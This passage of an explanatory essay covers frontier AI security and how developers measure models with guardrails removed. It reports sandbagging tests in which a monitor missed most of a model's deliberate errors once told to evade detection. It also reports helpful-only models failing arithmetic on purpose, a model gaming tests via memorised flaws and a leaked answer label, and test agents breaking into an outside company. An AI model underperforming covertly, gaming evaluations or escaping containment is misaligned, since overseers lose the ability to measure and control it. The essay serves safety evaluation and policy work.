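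None of the three companies has publicly claimed to meet SL5. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 Task Force's draft, so they at least take that kind of attacker seriously. According to the draft, though, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### Leaks, thefts and unauthorised access so far

In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral.

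Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model that did unusually well on tests. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

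Both leaks involved actual weights, and neither required a break-in at the company because the developer had given a copy to outsiders. The leaks are little evidence of how well developers protect weights they never share, since sending a file to many recipients is much riskier than running the model on one's own servers.

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The case concerned know-how for building and running AI systems, not model weights.

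Such know-how can be worth as much as weights to a rival that has its own computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 study, explains that it is also harder to protect. An important technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so limits on outgoing data don't prevent its theft. The follow-up applies the 2024 study's five classes of attacker to the theft of techniques and lists 44 kinds of attack, six of them new. But someone who steals a technique still has to train a model with it, and so can't use a model at once as a thief of weights can.

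The best-known incident of 2026 involved unauthorised access to a model rather than theft of its weights. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group that communicated over a private Discord channel gained access the same day. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed where to find the model, with the help of information about Anthropic's practices from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

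When Bloomberg published its report, the group still had access and had been using the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) also reported Anthropic's statement that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. None of these reports mentions anyone taking weights, so Anthropic could presumably end the access by closing the route the group used.

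Even so, the incident is discouraging. Access limits were the main guardrail for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and they failed on the first day without any sign of advanced hacking. This fits the views of the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted. Those experts rated several attacks on AI companies' know-how as feasible even for amateurs, mostly because of defenders' mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

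As of October 2026, no developer has publicly confirmed a theft of its closed frontier model weights. This is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. A criminal who stole such a model would probably sell it, publish it or demand a ransom, and the public would eventually hear about it. A state would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. RAND notes that capable intruders often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never learned of most state attacks they knew about. A developer might also not know about a theft, or might prefer not to disclose it.

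### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also use distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers so that it behaves somewhat like the original. The original weights never leave the developer, though news reports often call distillation theft.

Brown and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that distilled copies typically perform significantly below the original model. They distinguish distillation from model extraction, in which an attacker works out some of the actual weights from the model's answers. Researchers have recovered the exact final layer of a language model in this way, but that layer is a small part of the model.

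Distillation works better when the copier can see the original model's reasoning, which is one reason developers often hide it from users. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw that the security firm Xint says it found in OpenAI's system for condensing long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. This is not a report that a rival had used the flaw.

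Guardrails give some protection against distillation but can't protect against theft of weights. If the original model refuses to discuss how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a copy trained on its answers won't learn how from them, although it may still pick up general skill at planning experiments or writing code. The copier also has to send many requests through accounts that the developer can monitor and close, and once they are closed it has only the answers it has already collected.

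## How developers measure a model without its guardrails

Developers imitate an attacker to estimate what one would get from a model whose guardrails had failed. They decide what kind of attacker to imitate and what access that attacker has, obtain a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and try to get the best performance they can on dangerous tasks. They then compare the results with performance levels they chose beforehand.

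OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 beta version, covers most of this procedure. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Astra system card from September shows how the company now applies it.

### Choosing the attacker and their access

OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of who might use the model to cause severe harm and how. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, the attacker at the High threshold is a novice with a basic technical background who wants to create a known biological threat, while the attacker at the Critical threshold is an expert who wants to create a new one.

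These two people need different help, so OpenAI tests for different skills. It suspects that a novice would mostly get stuck in the laboratory, on unwritten know-how and on working out why an experiment failed, so in its High tests the model has to troubleshoot laboratory work. An expert is more likely to need help with ideas and design, so the Critical tests include tasks such as predicting how a change to a protein will affect its function.

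How far testers go in removing a model's guardrails depends on the access an attacker would have. Under its framework, OpenAI fine-tunes a model during testing if it plans to release the weights, because anyone who downloads them could do the same. It did this with gpt-oss. It also has to reassess a model it has already tested if it later publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune it.

If OpenAI plans to keep a model on its own servers, it expects an attacker to have only an account. But someone who stole the weights could also fine-tune them, so a test designed around an account holder may underestimate what a thief could do. OpenAI's framework addresses theft separately, through security controls.

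### Obtaining a version that hardly ever refuses

OpenAI's standard is a model version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the relevant tests. The company accepts that it may have to make a separate model for this.

OpenAI doesn't do this for every test. On its High-level biology tests, it used detectors to find the ordinary Astra model's refusals and counted them as correct answers. The scores below are percentages.

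| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, partly from images | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

How refusals are scored changes the conclusion only on the tacit-knowledge test. That test has 60 questions, so the two scores imply that Astra got 38 right and 6 wrong, and refused or only partly answered the other 16. If an unmitigated Astra guessed on those 16, with four options per question, it would get about 4 right and score 70 percent overall. If it did as well on them as on the other 44, it would score 86 percent. The warning level lies between these figures, and only testing a model that doesn't refuse could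 show which is more accurate.

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that also tested gpt-oss, makes the second assumption when it leaves refused questions out of its calculations. This is fair if the refused questions are about as hard as the answered ones, but it overstates the model's ability if the most dangerous questions are also the hardest. The choice of method made little practical difference for Astra, because its scores on two other tests were above their warning levels before any adjustment and OpenAI treated the model as having High capability anyway.

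Counting refusals as correct also means that a model can raise its adjusted score by refusing more. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training. Anyone comparing two models' adjusted scores could easily mistake more frequent refusals for greater capability.

OpenAI used helpful-only versions for its Critical-level biology tests as well, because it had trained Astra to refuse much of this work. Its usual adjustment would also be hard to apply, because most of these tests measure how closely predictions match laboratory results, and a refusal can't sensibly count as a perfect prediction.

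### Drawing out the best performance

A model that never refuses may still do badly if the tester prompts it poorly or gives it too little time. To avoid this, OpenAI's framework requires testing with the model's strongest settings and the best available scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a long task and divide the work among copies of itself.

OpenAI's security experts gave Astra long tasks attacking a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They provided source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of the model as assistants. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they couldn't suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, so OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had set a one-day limit. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public release's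 protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release.

Repeated attempts matter too. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds one time in five has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Irregular, a security company that evaluated Astra for OpenAI, gave it ten long hacking scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent. The number of scenarios solved at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target, while the average success rate is more relevant to one whose first failure may set off an alarm.

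Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into two hardened programs. The targets differed, so better elicitation may explain only part of the difference in results. Still, the results suggest different answers to whether Astra can break into well-protected systems on its own. OpenAI concluded that it can, which is roughly how the company defines Critical capability in cybersecurity.

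The most demanding form of elicitation is to train the model on the dangerous task, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. For Astra, OpenAI says it tried different prompts and scaffolds, and acknowledges that fine-tuning might bring out more capability.

### Comparing the score with a threshold

OpenAI defines the High threshold in biology by comparing the help a novice gets from the model with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. No automated test measures this directly, so for each test OpenAI chooses a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. These scores are the warning levels in the table above, which OpenAI calls indicative thresholds.

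Most of the High-level tests compare the model with human experts. Twelve scientists with PhDs took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI set the warning level at the 80th percentile of their scores. With only 12 people, that level depends heavily on how two or three of them did. The test also compares the model with experts on written questions, while the High threshold concerns how much a novice could achieve in a laboratory. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion that Astra should count as High.

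The warning levels for the Critical tests rest on even weaker evidence. OpenAI calls the new ones preliminary and bases them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all of these levels. It came closest on a test about the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, where it scored 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. Its better version scored 0.45 on predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, where the warning level is 0.75.

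OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the scores along with any known flaws in the tests. It can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. Outsiders can check the published scores against the warning levels, but they mostly have to trust the committee's judgement about everything else.

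### Which versions the companies test and report

OpenAI's practice differs between domains even within one system card. For biology, it reports adjusted scores on the High tests and, for most of the Critical tests, separate results for the ordinary and helpful-only models. For cybersecurity, it doesn't say which version it tested. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Users with standard access can hardly get it to write exploits, so its guardrails must have been largely off for that test. For AI self-improvement, the third domain in OpenAI's framework, the tests involve ordinary research work such as finding bugs, so refusals are unlikely to matter much.

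Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the tests that the company's scaling policy requires, which cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. Anthropic also reports on cyberattacks and influence campaigns. For influence campaigns, it described both versions of Claude Opus 5, so readers can tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it.

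In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. If Mythos 5.1, like Mythos 5, has the relevant safeguards lifted for trusted partners, its scores should be closer to raw capability than those of a model for general use. But a version for trusted partners isn't necessarily helpful-only and may still refuse requests that no legitimate partner would make.

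Readers can't tell how much of a low score reflects a lack of ability unless the refusal rate appears beside it. This is a problem in Meta's older cybersecurity study, where supposedly unguarded models still refused requests.

### What government and outside testers receive

Developers "frequently" give US government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the US standards agency. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. The announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with current agreements. It doesn't say which of these companies provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, or for which domains.

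The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This is particularly useful for nuclear weapons, a risk that OpenAI says nobody can fully study without classified information. A company can test whether its model refuses questions about nuclear weapons, but it may not be able to judge whether the answers would work.

The UK's AISI assessed how easily people could follow and monitor Astra's reasoning. In its account of that work, OpenAI doesn't mention any reduction in guardrails, but it describes other limits on what AISI could learn. AISI had little time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries that AISI expected from the user interface were missing. Even with a model that refuses nothing, an outside tester may miss a capability for lack of time or information.

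SecureBio had broader access to Astra. For capability tests, OpenAI gave it an ordinary pre-release version and a helpful-only one, with the classifiers off. OpenAI also provided separate guarded configurations, so SecureBio could examine how often the guardrails stopped the model. When the helpful-only version rebuilt biological AI models from published papers, it reached 83 percent of the published performance on average, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

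### Refusals and evasions that remain

A helpful-only model may still refuse a request, and a careless tester will count the refusal as a failure at the task. In 2026, researchers examined five existing models that were supposed to comply with every request: helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and two altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did.

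Starting from a base model doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the same researchers trained base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics, some of the models still often refused harmful requests. They may have learned to refuse from pretraining text that contains examples of AI assistants declining requests.

A model that no longer refuses can also still give evasive or misleading answers. The researchers asked about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The original Qwen3.5 model refused 21 percent of the time and gave the party's line 72.5 percent of the time. After refusal ablation, it never refused, but it gave the party's line 96.5 percent of the time. A tester who measured only refusals would have judged the edit a complete success. If a developer had trained a model to give vague or misleading answers about pathogens, removing its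 refusals might also leave those answers in place.

Testers can look for such evasions in their test transcripts. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a check on 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from the finished model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. This is an easy way to find obvious problems, but a deliberately wrong answer may be hard to recognise if the model gives it without comment.

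### Side effects of helpful-only training

Training a model to comply with harmful requests can also change how it responds to other prompts. One of the altered Qwen models, called Jinx, often gave alarming answers to a standard set of eight questions, including suggestions that users commit dangerous or criminal acts and wishes for world domination. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 gave much milder answers, but they sometimes included a wish for fewer safety filters so that it could help users better.

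To find the cause, the researchers trained three models of their own to stop refusing, including a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Many of the same problems appeared. The researchers didn't find these problems when they replaced the harmful examples with an equal amount of harmless material, so further training alone doesn't seem to cause them.

These changes don't necessarily affect scores on factual questions. They matter more when testers measure how useful the model is to a person or how it behaves on a long task. For example, most of the helpful-only models agreed with users who described delusions. A model that goes along with a user's mistakes would presumably make a poor laboratory adviser, so a test with novices might underestimate how much a better-trained version could help them.

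The researchers reduced many of the problems by also teaching the models a consistent character, based on a written description of how a helpful-only model should behave. The models became less hostile and seldom disowned their harmful answers. But they still often agreed with deluded users, and the versions with the most thorough character training were more likely to fail simple arithmetic on purpose when success seemed likely to hinder their goals.

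### Models that underperform on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a serious problem for testers because it looks like inability. The researchers found it in the helpful-only Opus 4.5 too. When they gave the model a goal and hinted that doing well at arithmetic would interfere with that goal, the model underperformed much more often than the ordinary version, which often recognised the situation as a test and ignored the hint.

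OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without getting caught. When told to do this, Astra lowered its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy questions from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A monitor then read the model's written reasoning for signs that it had failed on purpose. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's under the same instructions. The monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate errors on a programming test.

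Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging if Astra attempted it.

This makes one of the framework's safeguards hard to use. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to find elicitation methods that overcome the sandbagging or to rely on a cautious upper estimate from the results in which the model didn't sandbag. The second option requires testers to know which results those are, and they can't identify them with a monitor that misses nine in ten deliberate errors.

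### Scores that come out too high

Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it, then exploited a different one it had memorized in training. OpenAI thinks such memorization may have inflated Astra's perfect score, so it built another version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memorization doesn't explain most of its advantage.

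A test can also give away part of its answer. In one OpenAI test, models had to pick out the working proteins from groups of five without being told how many worked. Some unfinished versions of Astra figured out that there was always exactly one, because a label in the test software contained the words "single_true". The final model and the helpful-only version both scored zero, so the leak didn't inflate the published result. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because of the leak.

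Another test that OpenAI is retiring used a computer model to score DNA sequences designed by the AI system. OpenAI worried that a more capable system might learn to copy the scoring model's mistakes, which would raise its scores without making the sequences work better in real biology. OpenAI's newer tests compare predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements, which are harder to game because the AI system can't have had access to them.

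### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that does a dangerous task in a fair test is capable of it, but a failure shows only that the testers' methods didn't get it to succeed. Someone else may have a better scaffold or more patience, and better methods developed later can be used on the same model. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use, and plans to test again when methods change.

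Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper limit only on how many questions the model could have got right in that particular run. That limit doesn't account for better prompts, or for skills that an attacker would need but the test leaves out.

Developers add a safety margin to their assessments. OpenAI counts refusals as correct in the High tests, and on its protein-function test it reports the higher of the ordinary and helpful-only models' scores. It also acts before the evidence is complete. In August 2026, Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability, so it tightened security while testing continued.

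OpenAI's framework doesn't quantify the margin. Astra's score of 0.528 on the gene-therapy test would have to rise by about 14 percent to reach the warning level. Whether that gap is large enough depends on how much a determined attacker could raise the score, which varies a great deal by task, as the gpt-oss experiments showed. A developer could estimate the margin by having several teams test the same model independently and measuring the spread of their scores, but this would be expensive and slow.

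### The danger of the test itself

A reasonable objection to this work is that an unmitigated model is itself dangerous. Someone could steal or misuse it, and an agent that refuses nothing may do harm during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested with reduced refusals broke into an outside company, Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) describes the attack as planned and carried out autonomously. OpenAI then paused many such runs and tightened the rules for restarting them.

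The usual reply is that developers can limit who has access to the model and isolate it while it runs. Without testing, the released model would still have the dangerous ability, and an attacker might be the first to discover it. Much of the testing also carries little risk that the model will escape. A model that answers multiple-choice questions about viruses doesn't need an internet connection or hacking tools. The risk is mostly in long agent tests, where the model has to write and run programs.

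Developers can also remove only some of a model's guardrails. OpenAI described the helpful-only copy of Astra that it gave SecureBio as "bio-railfree", which suggests that OpenAI removed only the refusals related to biology. A copy like that would be less useful to a thief who wanted to attack computer networks, and might be less likely to misbehave in other domains.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company strengthened containment after July. It first stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one system shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It added encryption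 and stricter access controls for saved copies of its Astra model.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A fast agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, so the isolation has to hold for at least that long without help from staff. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

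These measures also slow down the tests meant to reveal the danger. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant share of the work on Astra was still on hold, although OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. Anthropic has also become more cautious. After incidents in cyber evaluations made it less certain, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

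The July break-in weakens the case that isolation is enough, because a company with plenty of money and security staff failed to contain its own agents. Stronger isolation may also make the results less realistic. OpenAI now runs ExploitGym, one of its hacking tests, entirely offline, and Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet. A real attacker would usually have that access. OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web in the browser test, where it eventually succeeded. To estimate most accurately what such a model can do, testers have to give it some of the access an attacker would have, which also makes it harder to contain.

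## Why raw capability matters when guardrails may fail

Testing a model without its guardrails takes time and carries some risk, so a developer needs a good reason to test more than the version it plans to release. The main reason is that results from the guarded version combine how well the guardrails hold with what the model can do when they fail.

Suppose two models each complete 2 percent of a set of dangerous tasks. One could do every task, but its guardrails block 98 percent of them. The other has no guardrails and is bad at the tasks. If all guardrails fail, the capable model's score rises to 100 percent and the weak model's stays at 2 percent. The capable model therefore needs excellent guardrails and well-protected weights, while developers could probably release the weak one with open weights. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers shows how often a model refused, but not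 how well it would have done if it had tried.

For multiple-choice questions, testers can sometimes measure a model's capability separately from its tendency to refuse, without removing any refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues looked at the probabilities a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the start of its reply, and took the most likely letter as its answer even if the model would have refused. Testers can't use this method to find out whether a model that refuses to write an exploit could have written one.

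### What better guardrails can't reduce

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how the two quantities combine:

expected extra harm = uplift × (attempts on the service × chance of bypass + chance of theft × attempts that follow)

Uplift here is how much full help from the model raises an attempt's chance of success. Multiplying it by the expected number of attempts with full help gives the expected number of extra successful attacks. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse the hosted model and 1 percent get past the guardrails, which makes 10 attempts with full help. If there is also a 2 percent chance that someone steals the weights, and 1,000 attempts would follow a theft, that adds 20 attempts on average, for an expected total of 30.

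| Situation | Helped attempts through the service | Helped attempts after theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Guardrails ten times better | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Theft ten times less likely | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If full help raises the chance of success by one percentage point, the 30 attempts produce 0.3 extra attacks on average. If it doesn't raise the chance at all, the extra harm is zero in every row, and the developer could have saved the cost of both improvements. Only a test of raw capability can show which case applies.

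The numbers are invented, and the formula is simplified. It uses one figure for uplift, although a novice with an account and a government with stolen weights would gain very different amounts. It assumes that every bypass gives the user the model's full help, although some jailbreaks make the answers worse. It also assumes that the chance of bypass is fixed, but a universal jailbreak that spreads online could raise that chance to nearly 100 percent for everyone until the developer fixes the weakness. Finally, it leaves out the possibility that strong guardrails discourage people from trying, and that defenders use the same model to prevent attacks.

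The average of 20 attempts for theft comes from a 1 in 50 chance that someone steals the weights and 1,000 attempts follow. In the other 49 cases there are none. A developer that mainly wants to avoid a disaster may reasonably care about theft more than the average suggests.

### Measuring guardrails by the time they cost

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, replace the chance of bypass with the time an attacker loses to the guardrails. Their attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The yearly risk is

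R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral averages that chance over all the novices. The developer estimates R for a world without the model and for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

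To get p(t) for the guarded model, the developer starts with the unmitigated one and adds the time spent on evasion:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unmitigated(r/Q)

Here r is the number of dangerous requests, Q is how many a novice would make per day if nothing were blocked, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the guardrails. Say a novice needs answers to 100 requests and would make 10 a day. Without guardrails, this takes 10 days. If getting past the guardrails takes another 30 days, the novice needs 40 days to reach the same chance of success, and many novices will have given up by then.

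A developer using this method must measure the risk from the model without guardrails before calculating the risk from the guarded one. Raw capability also affects how long a developer has to respond if the guardrails suddenly fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated many releases in which a universal jailbreak appeared and the model behaved from then on as if it had no guardrails. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer able to respond within one month would have been quick enough. A more capable model would leave less time, and they say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

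They call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Some of its assumptions are false, such as a fixed number of attempts per year, though they think developers can choose cautious values. The example also largely leaves out theft, because it assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the guardrails. A real developer would need separate evidence for that assumption, since theft accounted for two thirds of the helped attempts in the invented example above.

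### FAR.AI's four combinations

In their 2025 position paper, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI sort models by the results of both kinds of test. They match each combination to a release decision:

| | Guarded model reliably refuses | Guarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found without guardrails | Probably safe to host or to publish as open weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better guardrails before its next, more capable model |
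| Dangerous capability found without guardrails | May be safe to host with restrictions. Keep the weights secret and protect them, and make safeguards highly reliable before offering fine-tuning | Strengthen the guardrails before any release |

To show how this would work, they tested four models that have since been replaced. They had no access to versions without guardrails, so they estimated raw capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the released models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a classifier judged unsafe. An automated judge recorded how often each model complied with these requests.

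| Model | Correct on multiple choice | Complied with dangerous requests | Verdict if 60 percent correct is the limit | Verdict if the limit is 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Strengthen guardrails before any release | May be released, with better guardrails for later models |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | May be hosted with restrictions | Possibly safe even as open weights |
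| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even as open weights | Same |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even as open weights | Same |

Raising the capability limit from 60 to 80 percent would change GPT-4o from a model nobody should release to one fit for release. Lowering it to 50 percent would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the opposite direction. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of their own work, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call both the 60 percent limit and their 20 percent limit for compliance arbitrary. The four combinations of capability and compliance therefore help a developer only after someone has decided how much capability is dangerous.

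The compliance figures are also rough. A model that complied with 6 of the 39 requests would score 15 percent, but its true rate could plausibly fall between about 7 and 30 percent, so it may be above or below the limit. The researchers don't report using jailbreaks in this test, so a low rate shows that a model refuses plain requests but gives little evidence of how well it would withstand an attack.

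One result in the paper's appendix complicates the argument. When the researchers trained a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights to stop refusing, its refusal rate on the open-ended requests fell from 46 to 8 percent, but it answered only 15 percent of them correctly both before and after the training. Taken at face value, this means the training made the model more willing to help without making it more useful. The researchers distrust this measure, with some reason, because the judge marked 18 percent of a smaller model's answers correct even though that model had refused 84 percent of the requests. Still, a large drop in refusals doesn't prove a large uplift.

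The problem extends beyond GPT-4o. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers a wider range of models and reports that many combined extensive knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry with inadequate guardrails.

### Whether one good safety argument is enough

A developer might object that it needs only one sound argument that a release is safe, either that the model can't do anything dangerous even without its guardrails or that its refusals reliably hold. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a particular setting.

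Bowen and colleagues reply that test results also help a developer plan. Weak refusals in a harmless model are a warning about the next model, and if a model has a dangerous ability but strong refusals, the company has reason to spend more on protecting the weights.

A stronger reply is that the two arguments cover different attacks. Evidence that the model is harmless without its guardrails covers jailbreaks, fine-tuning and theft, provided the testers drew out its best performance, whereas evidence that it refuses harmful requests covers only the attacks the testers tried, on servers the developer controls. Even the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which relies on guardrails, needs a measurement of the model without them.

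For harmless models, though, the objection is mostly right. If a model falls far short of any dangerous ability even without guardrails, its developer can skip testing its refusals without putting the public at risk from its misuse, though the developer loses practice in such testing that it will want later.

### Whether worst-case scores exaggerate the risk

A raw capability score describes a model without its guardrails. Most people who want to misuse a hosted model will never have that version, and many would use it ineffectively if they did. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, defines risk as the expected harm over a period of time. By that definition, a model's risk can depend on how its developer deploys it.

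The objection is correct that a high score is only one input to a risk estimate, and anyone who presents it as the estimate is exaggerating. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how other industries usually distinguish between inherent risk, which exists before any protective measures, and residual risk, which remains afterwards. A developer that knows only the residual risk can't tell how much its guardrails reduce the risk, or how bad it would be if they failed.

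Several cautious estimates can also combine to produce an excessively cautious result. If a developer doubles its estimates of uplift, the number of attempts and the chance of bypass, its estimate of the harm from jailbreaks becomes eight times as large. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations may amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. A developer can limit this by making each estimate as realistic as possible and adding one explicit safety margin at the end.

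For open-weight models, the worst case is much closer to the ordinary case. Tse and colleagues want developers to test for it before release. They also consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A country that requires companies to screen DNA orders could safely tolerate a more capable biology model than a country that doesn't. But people everywhere can download published weights, so how prepared the least prepared countries are probably matters more than how prepared the developer's own country is.

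### When similar models are already available

Another objection is that a dangerous ability does little extra damage if attackers can already get it elsewhere. This objection concerns marginal risk, which is the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, such as the tools people had before. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers base their decisions on marginal risk. The formula above also takes it into account, because uplift is by definition a comparison with the tools an attacker already has.

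Measuring how much risk a model adds is usually easier than estimating the total risk of a rare catastrophe. It also stops a company from spending heavily on guardrails that protect nobody. But the increase has to be expressed as an absolute number, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks.

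Most of the disagreement is over the baseline. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the tools available in 2021. A company can also compare a model with its own previous one or with a competitor's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, found that at least six companies' safety frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to comparisons with competitors. Such a company might weaken its guardrails after a rival releases an equally capable model with less protection.

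OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in response to a rival's model only if it rigorously confirms that the model has High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, and judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

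Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make the necessary comparison. A company has trouble measuring its own models' capabilities, and it knows about a rival's models mostly from published claims, which may be exaggerated. It also can't see all the rival's safeguards. If it overestimates the rival's model or underestimates its guardrails, it may weaken its own protection for no good reason.

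Even a correct comparison may not show that total risk stays the same. An attacker who already has one unguarded model may gain little from a second, but could combine two models with different strengths. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, also become more common as more people use poorly guarded models.

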